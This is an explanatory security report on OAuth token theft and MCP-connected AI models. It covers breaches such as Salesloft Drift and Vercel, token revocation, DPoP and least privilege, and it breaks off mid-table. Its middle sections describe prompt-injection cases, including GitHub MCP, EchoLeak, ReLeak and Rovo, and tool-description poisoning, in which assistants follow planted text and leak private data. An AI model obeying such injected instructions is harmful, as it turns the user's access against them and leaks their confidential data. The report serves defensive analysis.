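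The researchers showed that the checks were missing, but not that criminals had exploited this. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Most of these attacks also require a user to open a malicious link, and usually to approve something.

Poor OAuth security is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, *OAuch* (2022), which found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. *OAuch* got past PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the servers in the MCP sample. The samples aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a widespread practice of skipping checks that look optional carried over to MCP, and that MCP's rapid growth perhaps made it somewhat worse.

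The manufacturer can learn little from the study about the large platforms' own servers, but a good deal about the smaller tools that employees might add beside them. Before approving one of these tools, the administrator can ask its maker how clients register, whether PKCE is mandatory, and whether the server gets its own token for any service behind it. If the maker can't answer, it probably hasn't made the checks.

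## Stolen tokens and revocation

The checks on clients and servers help a token reach the right assistant. They offer much less protection once a thief has copied the token, because anyone who holds an ordinary bearer token can use it. In August 2025, attackers used tokens from a single AI chat product to reach customer records at possibly more than 700 organizations.

### How a stolen token differs from a stolen password

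A thief with the purchasing employee's password still has to sign in, and the identity provider may ask for a second factor, detect an unfamiliar device or email the employee about the new sign-in. A thief with the assistant's token skips all of this, because the employee has already signed in and the platform checks only the token.

Changing the password may not stop a stolen token either. The platform doesn't need the password to check a token, so the token can keep working unless the platform is designed to reject it after a password change. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation does this. According to a blog post by the company Everywan, a password change is one of five events that make the system cut off access before a token expires. An employee who uses several platforms can't assume they all work this way.

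The use of a stolen token is also hard to notice. Microsoft (2026) reviewed a year of thefts from companies that use Salesforce and found that the attackers' requests often looked just like the approved application's. The requests set off none of the usual warnings about odd sign-ins. At the manufacturer, Slack's log would list a thief's searches under the purchasing employee, the assistant or both.

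### Five ways to end access

People use "disconnect" and "revoke" loosely for actions that have different effects:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One signed-in browser or app | Tokens that assistants already hold | The user, an administrator or the service |
| Expiry of the access token | That token | The refresh token can get another | Nobody has to act; the platform sets the lifetime |
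| Revoking the refresh token | New access tokens | The current access token, until it expires | The platform, often at the request of a user, an administrator or the assistant's maker |
| Removing the grant | The assistant's permission to act for that user | The user can approve it again | The user or an administrator |
| Removing or blocking the application | Its connections across the organization | Copies of data it has already taken | An administrator, or the platform for all its customers |

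If the purchasing employee signs out of Slack in the browser, for example, the assistant's token still works.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes two ways for an employee to disconnect Gmail or Drive: a button in Claude and a page in the employee's Google account settings. After a theft, the Google page is safer. Because Google checks the token, removing the grant there should disable every copy, while the button in Claude might delete only Claude's own copy.

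Revoking an application's token doesn't stop it from regaining access. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns that an account can grant the permissions again. An employee whose assistant stops working will probably click "Connect" without asking why, and if the thief is still inside the assistant maker's systems, the thief will get the new token too. The administrator should therefore block the application before revoking its tokens.

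Since 2014, Google has let administrators see when users authorize applications and revoke their tokens, as *Increased visibility and control with OAuth token audit reporting* (2014) announced. Google updates its list of accessed apps 48 hours after a token changes, which makes the list less useful in an emergency. Revoking an add-on's data access also doesn't block its Google Chat app, which needs no OAuth scopes to run, so Google's *Manage data access for admin-installed Marketplace apps* tells administrators to uninstall it.

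### One hour or ten days

Suppose the assistant's access token lasts one hour, and a thief copies it together with a refresh token that stays valid for another ten days. The thief can keep trading the refresh token for new access tokens until the last minute of the tenth day, and the final access token then works for up to an hour more:

longest access = (10 × 24) + 1 = 241 hours

| What the thief has | What the firm does | Longest access |
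|---|---|---|
| Access token only | Nothing | 1 hour |
| Both tokens | Nothing | 241 hours |
| Both tokens | Revokes only the refresh token after three days | 73 hours |
| Both tokens | Has the platform cancel both after three days | 72 hours |

The one-hour token is less safe than it looks from the figures. At 50 calls a minute, a thief could make 3,000 calls in that hour, or ten for each of the manufacturer's public channels, and could copy much of the archive. The refresh token mainly adds access to whatever people write over the next ten days, which could include the firm's final bid.

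### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Drift talks to a company's customers instead of its staff, but like an outside assistant, it holds tokens for the company's systems. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to Salesforce to track their dealings with buyers.

The intrusion began months before anyone lost Salesforce data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes a statement by Salesloft that an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code storage service, between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

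The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large volumes of data, including customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. The attacker also deleted the export jobs, but this didn't affect the logs, so customers could still investigate.

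On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft's notice that day mentioned a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that it didn't disclose the token theft, which customers learned about from Google on 26 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

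At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August. On 9 August, the attacker had also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't reach the rest of a company's mail. Google revoked the tokens, switched off the integration and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

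Salesforce's and Google's software had worked as designed, because the tokens were valid, but no check confirmed that the requests came from Drift. Some came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and Salesforce accepted them. Salesloft later took Drift offline and replaced the stolen credentials. But CyberScoop notes that the company didn't explain how the attacker entered its GitHub account or obtained the tokens, or why it kept them in that cloud environment. Outsiders therefore can't tell which protection inside Salesloft failed.

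### One maker holds many customers' tokens

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the scale of the theft to where the tokens were stored. Salesloft kept them in its own cloud, so each customer's data was only as safe as that cloud, even though customers thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce.

The same is true of an assistant that connects from its maker's servers. If 700 firms the size of the manufacturer each connected 400 employees to eight services, the maker would hold tokens for:

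700 × 400 × 8 = 2,240,000 grants

The manufacturer could secure its own passwords and laptops and still have its messages stolen in a break-in at the assistant's maker. Unused grants add to the risk. Microsoft observes that organizations often set up applications for temporary use and rarely remove them, and its security software now flags those inactive for 90 days or more.

Keeping the tokens on employees' laptops wouldn't obviously be safer. A large assistant maker can afford a security team and special hardware to protect its keys, while any of 400 employees may install a malicious program. A break-in at the maker is probably less likely than an infection of one of those laptops, but it would affect every customer at once.

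### Gainsight and the secrets inside stolen data

Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, was one of the companies breached with tokens from the Drift theft. It acknowledged this on 3 September 2025, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In November, Salesforce noticed unusual activity in Gainsight's apps. It immediately revoked all the apps' access and refresh tokens and removed the apps from its marketplace, as TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports.

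The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have reached 285 more Salesforce systems through Gainsight, using secrets from the Drift theft. Google estimated that more than 200 systems were potentially affected, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight App Tokens After Suspected OAuth Abuse*. Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* reports that Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had data affected. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because an attacker can have access to a system without taking anything. But ShinyHunters had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to extort the victims, and Gainsight had a reason to understate the damage.

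If the group's account of its methods is true, revoking the Drift tokens in August came too late to prevent the November thefts. The attackers had already copied data that contained other credentials. After Drift, Google advised searching the exposed records for passwords and keys and replacing them all. For a Slack workspace this could take weeks, since employees paste passwords into messages and forget about them.

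Attackers were still using this approach in June 2026. Microsoft reports that someone broke into Klue, a market intelligence service, and used its credentials to take data from customers' Salesforce systems.

### Context.ai and Vercel

In April 2026, an AI tool's connection to Google Workspace led to a break-in at Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and applications. A Vercel employee used a product from Context.ai, which makes an AI office suite. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the incident to malware at Context.ai around February, after which attackers used the company's Google Workspace OAuth tokens.

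Vercel said in a statement, quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, that the attacker used access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account. From there the attacker reached some of Vercel's internal environments and read settings not marked as sensitive, which can include passwords and keys for customers' projects. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

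The Drift attacker stole data that Drift's tokens gave access to. At Vercel, the attacker used the employee's work account to reach systems that had no connection to Context.ai. An administrator reviewing an AI tool therefore has to consider what else the connected account can access, which the list of scopes doesn't show.

Vercel was probably one of many victims. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, the company said the compromise of the tool's app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations. Vercel also published the app's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could look for the app in their own lists and block it.

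### Stolen Claude sessions

In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed some Claude users that malware on their computers had copied their session cookies, which keep a browser signed in. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains that the theft avoids two-factor authentication, which protects only the sign-in.

Anthropic said that a "bad actor" had used the sessions to enter accounts and consume the victims' paid usage. It described the malware as a general type that collects passwords and cookies from many programs, and said it had no reason to think Claude was the source. It signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorized charges. It also warned them to remove the malware before signing in again, since the malware would otherwise steal the new session too.

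In *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), Malwarebytes infers that free use of Claude is the likely motive and adds that exposed data could help with fraud or further attacks. The passages of Anthropic's email that Malwarebytes and Zorz quote mention no connected Gmail, Drive or Slack account, so they are not evidence that anyone searched a company's workspace through a hijacked Claude account.

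A thief who got into the purchasing employee's Claude account could still search Slack without having the Slack token. The thief would ask Claude to search, and Claude would use the token it already holds. Slack would receive an ordinary request from Anthropic's servers. If Claude asked for approval, the thief could click "Allow".

The thief could also read old chats. Anthropic keeps the data that Claude retrieves from Google with the chat until the user deletes it. Disconnecting Google Drive would stop new searches there, but a contract that Claude quoted last month would still be in the chat history.

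Okta examined one collection of stolen data that criminals released as a free sample on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers and included 561 Anthropic login tokens, 164 of which (29%) hadn't expired. It also included 9,829 Google tokens, 9,213 of which (94%) hadn't expired, though the Google count includes personal accounts and all of Google's services. Okta checked expiry dates but didn't try the tokens, so some may have been useless because the user had signed out. The sample also can't show how common such thefts are overall. But the difference between the two companies suggests that session lifetimes greatly affect how many stolen tokens a thief can still use.

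### Shorter lifetimes and rotation

The simplest defense is to make tokens expire sooner. If the manufacturer's 3,200 connections were all in use, one-hour access tokens would need 3,200 renewals an hour and five-minute tokens 38,400. Software can handle that, but the assistants would depend more on the authorization server. A ten-minute outage would stop every assistant with five-minute tokens, but only about one in six with one-hour tokens.

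A short-lived access token offers little protection if the thief also has a long-lived refresh token. Shortening the refresh token's life makes more work for employees. If it lasted one day, each of the 400 employees would have to reconnect up to eight services every morning, and they would soon stop reading the approval screens. Enterprise-Managed Authorization avoids most of these repeated approvals.

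Rotation makes a stolen refresh token easier to detect. Each time the assistant uses its refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief and the assistant both hold the same token, whichever uses it second presents a canceled token. This reuse shows that two parties have the token, and the server can then revoke the whole grant.

Rotation exposes a theft only if both the thief and the assistant try to renew. If the employee is on vacation and the assistant is idle, the thief can keep renewing for the full ten days without a conflict. Rotation also fails against someone who stays inside the maker's systems and copies each new token as it arrives. It can also lock out a legitimate assistant. If the connection drops before the new token arrives, the assistant tries the old one again and looks like a thief. Servers therefore often accept the old token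 for a short grace period, during which a fast thief can use it too.

### Tokens tied to a key

To use Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the assistant first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and shows the public one to the authorization server, which puts a fingerprint of it in the token:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer@pumps.example",
  "aud": "https://messages.platform.example",
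  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-public-key" }
}
```

With every request, the assistant sends a short statement of what it is requesting and when, signed with its private key. The platform checks the signature and compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log or backup can't produce the signature.

A thief who steals both a token and its private key can use the token anywhere, so the maker needs to store the two separately. The best arrangement is to keep the key in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. An attacker who controlled the maker's servers could still get requests signed, but only until the maker removed the attacker. Without an account of how the attacker took Drift's tokens, nobody outside Salesloft can say whether DPoP would have prevented the thefts.

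The main drawback of DPoP is that both the platform and the assistant have to support it. A platform that requires DPoP shuts out older assistants, while one that makes it optional still accepts ordinary bearer tokens from assistants that don't use it.

Device-Bound Session Credentials apply the same idea to browser cookies, so a cookie copied to another computer doesn't work there. This would be a good defense against the Claude thefts. Okta reports that Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too. It doesn't stop malware from using the session on the infected computer. Malware developers quickly found ways around an earlier Chrome protection that encrypts sensitive browser data.

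### Address lists and shared warnings

A platform can also restrict an application's token to network addresses that the application's maker has listed. For Drift, such a list would have blocked the requests that came through Tor, though the attacker might have sent them from Drift's own cloud instead. The maker has to keep the list current, because omitting an address cuts off every customer served from it. The method suits assistants that run in the cloud much better than programs on laptops, whose addresses change when users switch networks.

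Neither a list of allowed IP addresses nor a key-bound Slack token would stop someone who had stolen a Claude session, because Claude would still make the requests from the right address with the right key. Only Anthropic, or an identity provider that monitors the session, could notice that a different person was typing.

Companies are therefore trying to share warnings through the Shared Signals Framework, which lets one service notify another when something about a user or device has changed. If the manufacturer's security software found malware on the purchasing employee's laptop, it could alert the identity provider, which could end the employee's sessions in other applications. Okta sells a version of this called Universal Logout.

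Each service has to accept the warnings and act on them, and a false alarm can lock an employee out of everything at once. Someone also has to detect the problem first. Everywan points out that an infected computer isn't among the five events that trigger Microsoft's system. The system responds to an infection only if Microsoft's risk detection, or a connected product, raises the user's risk level to high.

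When attackers break into the assistant maker's systems, the warning has to come from the maker. Salesloft knew of a problem with Drift by 20 August, but the Drift Email tokens apparently remained valid until Google investigated them about a week later. A prompt warning that covered every token Drift held would have let Google revoke them the same day. The manufacturer can't arrange such warnings alone, but its contract can require the maker to notify it and the platforms within hours of a suspected theft, before the maker knows exactly which tokens were stolen.

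## When the token is valid but the request is not what the user wanted

An attacker doesn't need to steal the assistant's token if they can get the assistant to use it for them. Suppose someone breaks into the Slack account of the supplier's account manager and posts an ordinary-looking message about deliveries in the channel shared with the manufacturer. The message also asks any AI system that reads it for the manufacturer's plans for the pending deal.

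The next day, the employee asks the assistant about the pump housings, and its search returns the message. The model receives the employee's question and the stranger's passage in the same conversation, and it may treat both as instructions. If it does, it can search the deal channel, find the director's remark about the bid and post it where the supplier can read it.

Slack has no reason to refuse these requests. The token is genuine, the administrator has approved the assistant, the employee belongs to both channels, and the scopes cover searching and posting. The requests come from the assistant maker's own servers, so neither a list of allowed addresses nor a token tied to a key would stop them. Slack's audit logs of MCP activity would presumably show a search and a post that the employee was allowed to make.

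Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a way around authorization and a variant of the confused deputy problem. They distinguish who delegated authority to the assistant from where the text behind a particular action came from, and OAuth deals only with the delegation. An employee may have authorized the assistant to post in Slack, but nothing in the token records that a stranger's message prompted a particular post. Surapani and colleagues want systems to consider both facts at every tool call. Their review of 89 sources lists this kind of enforcement, at the moment of action, among the main unresolved gaps.

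### Three conditions for a leak

The software developer Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant. The manufacturer meets all of them:

| Condition | At the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | The assistant can search the deal channel |
| Exposure to text written by outsiders | The supplier's staff write in the shared channel |
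| A way to send data out | The assistant can post in the shared channel |

The shared channel alone meets two of the conditions, because the attacker can use it both to reach the assistant and to collect the result. The third condition is easy to overlook because an assistant can send data out without posting a message. For example, if it opens a web page, the request goes to whoever runs the site and can include workspace data.

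Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but an outsider can still do harm. Without permission to post, the assistant couldn't leak the director's remark to the supplier, but it could still give the employee a false delivery date.

A June 2025 demonstration closely resembles the supplier example. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarizes how researchers at the security company Cato Networks attacked a setup that used Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider filed a support ticket, and an employee's assistant processed it with the employee's permissions. The assistant could then write internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

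### GitHub's MCP server

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the Zurich research company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on assistants that use GitHub, where developers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The company's Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted instructions in an issue and then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model followed the instructions, read the user's private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one.

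The published material included the names of private projects, a plan to move abroad and a salary. The researchers used demonstration repositories, not a real victim's data, but the attack could have reached any private repository that the user's token covered. No check stopped the assistant from moving text from a private repository to a public one in the same session. Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many people choose "Always Allow".

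In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what assistants send to public repositories and blocking any passwords or keys it detects. The scanner wouldn't recognize other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues and proposed code changes before the model reads them. It also added an optional lockdown mode, which stops the assistant from reading contributions to public repositories from anyone without permission to change the code.

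Lockdown mode removes much of the exposure to outsiders, but a developer who wants help with bug reports from strangers has to leave it off. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*, a flaw in the mode also let a server shared by several people run lockdown checks for all of them with the first user's credentials.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

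Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, had the same weakness, although it can read a customer's Microsoft 365 data without an outside company holding a token. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that an outsider could steal data by sending an employee one email. Copilot could retrieve the email later, while answering an ordinary question, and follow the instructions in it. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, so researchers call the attack "zero-click".

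Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attack could reach anything in Copilot's conversation, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, files and Teams chats. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also records no use of the flaw by real attackers.

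The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its removal of links to outside sites, and its restrictions on where the browser could load content from. Ravia argues that a more basic check was missing, one that would stop text from outside the organization from directing the model to data inside it. Filters are a weak substitute because work email is full of legitimate instructions, and an instruction to an AI system can look like one to a colleague.

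Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have protected customers in the meantime. Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

### Workspace assistants in 2026

The same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Copilot on 3 December 2026 (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). As with EchoLeak, an unread email could lead Copilot to send out confidential data. Faisal (2026), *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's defenses against injected text blocked none of the three attacks. Cato knew of no affected customers. It had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed one in September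 and the other two in November.

Since EchoLeak, Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, and each ability added a new way to leak data. Microsoft could block each route with a conventional fix on its own servers, but Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made".

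In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a different attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which used a flaw that Microsoft rated critical. The instructions came in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which the employee had to click, rather than in a stored document. Keeping outsiders' messages away from the assistant therefore wouldn't have prevented the attack. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists email messages, meeting details and one-time sign-in codes among the data it could expose, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* adds indexed files.

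*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the AI security company PromptArmor, reports that hidden instructions in a file or support ticket could make Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, send out Jira tickets, Confluence documents and data from connected services. Rovo didn't adequately check the web addresses it opened, and it didn't ask the user for approval. The attack worked even if an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organization, which administrators could easily have believed would prevent it. PromptArmor says that it told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

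Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks, and the accounts include no identified company that lost data to a criminal. That is less reassuring than it would be for a stolen password, because a victim might never have a reason to investigate. After PromptArmor's attack, the user's chat showed the expected answer and no sign of the theft.

### Asana: when the server mixes up its customers

A bug in Asana's MCP server put customer data at risk without any injected text or misled model. Asana found the bug itself on 4 June 2025. Its disclosure, quoted by UpGuard (2025), said the server "could have potentially exposed certain information" from one customer to MCP users at others. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) puts the number of affected customers at about 1,000 and lists tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files among the data that may have been exposed. Asana's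 wording leaves open whether anyone saw another company's data.

Asana's server lacked the check that keeps customers' data separate, which a server has to apply whenever it looks up a record. An employee could have asked a reasonable question through an assistant that was working properly and received another customer's project plan. Asana had introduced the server as an optional feature a month earlier. According to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Asana switched the feature off from 5 to 17 June, fixed the bug and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect.

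The manufacturer couldn't have prevented this by training its staff or choosing a better model. It could have limited the damage, because the exposure was confined to data within the MCP user's permissions. Asana could fix the fault completely because a program can reliably check which customer owns a record. Programmers have no equally reliable rule for deciding whether a sentence in a message is an instruction.

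### Several servers, one assistant

The three conditions don't have to occur in the same service. An assistant could read hostile text in a support ticket, search Slack for confidential plans and send them out through a mail server. Each of the three connections might look acceptable when reviewed on its own.

Suppose that six of the manufacturer's eight connected services hold confidential data, three contain text from outsiders and two can send something outside the firm. The number of possible routes is:

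6 × 3 × 2 = 36

An administrator who reviews each service separately can find at most two of the 36 routes, because only two services can send anything out. Adding a newsletter tool that only sends email and holds nothing confidential would create 18 more routes, for a total of 6 × 3 × 3 = 54, even though the tool looks harmless by itself.

Slack tells developers to "think carefully" before mixing its MCP server with others, because servers differ in security, stability and usage. This is good advice, but it's hard to see who can follow it. The developer of an assistant doesn't know which servers a customer will add later. The employee who adds them probably hasn't read Slack's developer documentation, and Slack can't see the other connections.

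The firm's administrator is in a better position, at least if employees can't add servers themselves. Whenever someone requests a new service, the administrator can check what the assistant could read and send with everything connected. Invariant Labs suggests a stricter rule for GitHub that limits an assistant to one repository per session. A similar rule for workspaces would stop the leak from the deal channel to the supplier, but it would also stop the assistant from turning a Slack discussion into an Asana task, which is the sort of job people connect it for.

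### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The model relies on tool descriptions that an MCP server's operator writes, so a dishonest operator can put instructions for the model in them. Invariant Labs calls this tool poisoning. The GitHub attack, by contrast, worked with tools that everyone had good reason to trust.

An administrator might notice a suspicious tool description during a review, but the operator can change the description afterwards. Suppose the manufacturer approves a small translation tool whose description says it translates text. Three months later, another company buys the tool and rewrites the description so that the model includes recent Slack messages with each request, supposedly for context. The assistant fetches the new description automatically. Nobody sees a consent screen, because the Slack token and its scopes haven't changed. The translation company doesn't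 need the token, since the assistant sends it the messages.

The re-approval rule that Slack applies to Slackbot's servers wouldn't catch this either, because the domain hasn't changed.

The assistant's maker could catch such a change by storing a fingerprint of each tool description at approval and suspending the tool if the fingerprint changes. Computing fingerprints with a function such as SHA-256 takes little processing, but reviewing the changes takes people's time, and most changes will be legitimate improvements. If each of eight services revised its descriptions once a month, an administrator would have 96 changes a year to read. If the assistant instead asked all 400 employees to approve each change, they would receive a total of 38,400 prompts a year, and few employees would read the text.

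A fingerprint of the description doesn't cover the program behind it. Without changing the description, the operator can start keeping the text that customers send for translation, or return a translation with instructions added. Approving an MCP server is therefore partly a decision to trust its operator's future conduct. A contract with the operator, or a limit on what the assistant may send to the server, can matter more than the wording the administrator approved.

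### How often a model gives way

Claude 4 Opus followed the planted instructions in 2025, but it's now an old model, so that result is weak evidence about the assistants companies use today. ReLeak is better evidence because it shows that an attack could still succeed against a major vendor's assistant in the summer of 2026, even with dedicated filters in place. Neither result provides a failure rate, because researchers disclose attacks that worked. Measuring a rate requires making many attempts on a particular model and counting the attacks that failed as well.

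Even a very low rate might not be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model resists | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99.9% of the time | 10% | 63% |

An attacker can get many attempts from one message. If ten of the manufacturer's employees have assistants that can read the supplier channel, and each assistant retrieves the message ten times, the attacker gets 100 attempts.

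The formula probably overstates the risk from one message, since a model that resists it once is likely to resist it again. But it can understate the risk from a patient attacker. Many assistants are open to the public, so the attacker can test different wordings on a private account and send only one that worked through the supplier channel. That message can be more likely to succeed than the average over many test messages suggests.

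Slack's scope check is much more dependable than a model's resistance to injected instructions, because wording can't change which scopes a token has. A model that resists 99% of injected instructions still follows one in a hundred. If the model is the only protection, that weakness is comparable to a sign-in page accepting one wrong password in a hundred, which would make the page useless.

Better resistance still helps because it forces an attacker to take more time and send more messages that somebody might notice. The acceptable failure rate depends on what the assistant can reach. One failure in a thousand may be tolerable for an assistant that can read only the cafeteria menu, but hardly for one that can read the deal channel and post to the supplier.

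### Who is responsible

Slack tells companies that MCP in Slack "isn't a new security surface" because the same approvals, permissions and logs apply. Slack says this about its own assistant, Slackbot, but part of the argument also applies to outside assistants. An injected message can't give the purchasing employee's assistant access to a channel that the employee can't open. But those controls establish what the employee may do, so they don't stop an attacker from using the employee's access through the assistant.

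Slack takes precautions beyond those its slogan describes. It launched Slackbot's MCP connections with read-only tools, plans to require confirmation of every write or delete action, and has measures to reduce prompt injection. An outside assistant runs on another company's servers, so the manufacturer can't assume the assistant has the same protections.

Invariant Labs puts the responsibility on whoever builds the agent. It says that GitHub's server code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing its server alone. Invariant stood to gain from this view because it offered software for monitoring agents. GitHub's later changes suggest that a platform can do quite a lot, because it has a record of who wrote each piece of text. Slack can identify which messages in a shared channel come from the supplier, and could label them or let an assistant exclude them.

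Developers can also avoid the GitHub attack by checking each action before they approve it, as DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports. But Yan's experiment showed that people approve many overreaching actions even when the prompts are clear. Checking would not have helped with EchoLeak, which gave the user nothing to approve.

The simplest solution would be for the model to always recognize an outsider's instructions, but Invariant Labs argues that general training can't anticipate every organization's security needs. The supplier channel is a good example. The employee might well want the assistant to give the supplier information from an engineering channel, and the model can't distinguish the deal channel from that one unless someone specifies the difference.

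| Party | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Identify who wrote each message and refuse certain actions | The rest of the conversation and the other connections |
| Assistant's maker | Control how data moves between all connected services | The customer's rules about what must stay apart |
| Model's developer | Train the model to resist injected text | A guarantee that it always will |
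| Customer | Choose which services and permissions to combine | A view of what the model does with them |

The assistant's maker probably bears the most responsibility, because only the maker can see the whole conversation and stop the assistant before it copies text from one service to another. But a clearer division of responsibility won't solve the problem by itself. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the platform that holds the data, as well as the filters between them, and researchers still found the same kind of flaw there a year after EchoLeak.

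The manufacturer can remove one of the three conditions without waiting for the other parties to agree, probably most easily by withholding the assistant's permission to post.

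## Least privilege: narrowing access to the task

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. An accident or an attack then does less damage, because the program has less authority to misuse. Withholding the assistant's permission to post is a simple application of the principle.

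The principle is easiest to apply when someone can work out the job in advance, as with an app that posts calendar reminders in one channel. An outside assistant's job changes with every request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a broad GitHub token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize one repository's open issues. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated, but it would not let the assistant repair code if the user asked for that next.

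Organizations tend to grant AI agents too much access. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes company agents that typically have access to every tool their role might need, whatever the task. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that a badly set permission can do more harm with an agent than with an ordinary service account, because agents chain actions across systems and nobody approves each step.

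### How an MCP client chooses its scopes

The Model Context Protocol is designed to start an assistant with little access and add more when a task needs it. Under its July 2026 rules, a server that refuses a request for lacking a token should name the scopes the request needs. The assistant then asks the authorization server for those scopes. If the refusal names none, the assistant asks for every scope on the refusing server's published list.

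When the assistant later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses again and names the scopes the operation requires. The assistant can then use step-up authorization, which means asking for a token with more scopes, usually by sending the employee back to the consent screen.

According to Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a general-purpose client requests the whole published list of scopes because it usually doesn't know a service well enough to choose among them, so it leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. This seems to contradict least privilege, but the list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic use requires. The guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server's developer makes that mistake and leaves the scopes out of the challenge, assistants will request full access on first contact, and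 the studies of consent fatigue suggest that many users will accept.

A server's developer can also decide which scopes to include in each challenge. The narrowest option is to include only those the current operation needs. The guidance recommends adding scopes that people commonly use together, and permits adding others the client may need soon. Each addition can save the employee a later prompt, but it also gives the assistant authority it may never use.

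Some clients don't handle step-up well. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a call without the right scope produced an error, and that the only way to approve more access was to log out and consent again. On OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec* describes a discrepancy between the protocol's step-up rule and OpenAI's instructions for app developers. Developers who can't rely on step-up have a good reason to request every scope at the start.

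### Three requests and a growing token

Suppose the manufacturer shares its project tracker with the supplier, and the tracker's MCP server names only the scope that each operation needs. In one week, the purchasing employee makes three requests:

| Request | Scope it needs | Scopes on the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: list this week's tasks | `tasks:read` | `tasks:read` |
| Tuesday: mark a task as done | `tasks:write` | `tasks:read`, `tasks:write` |
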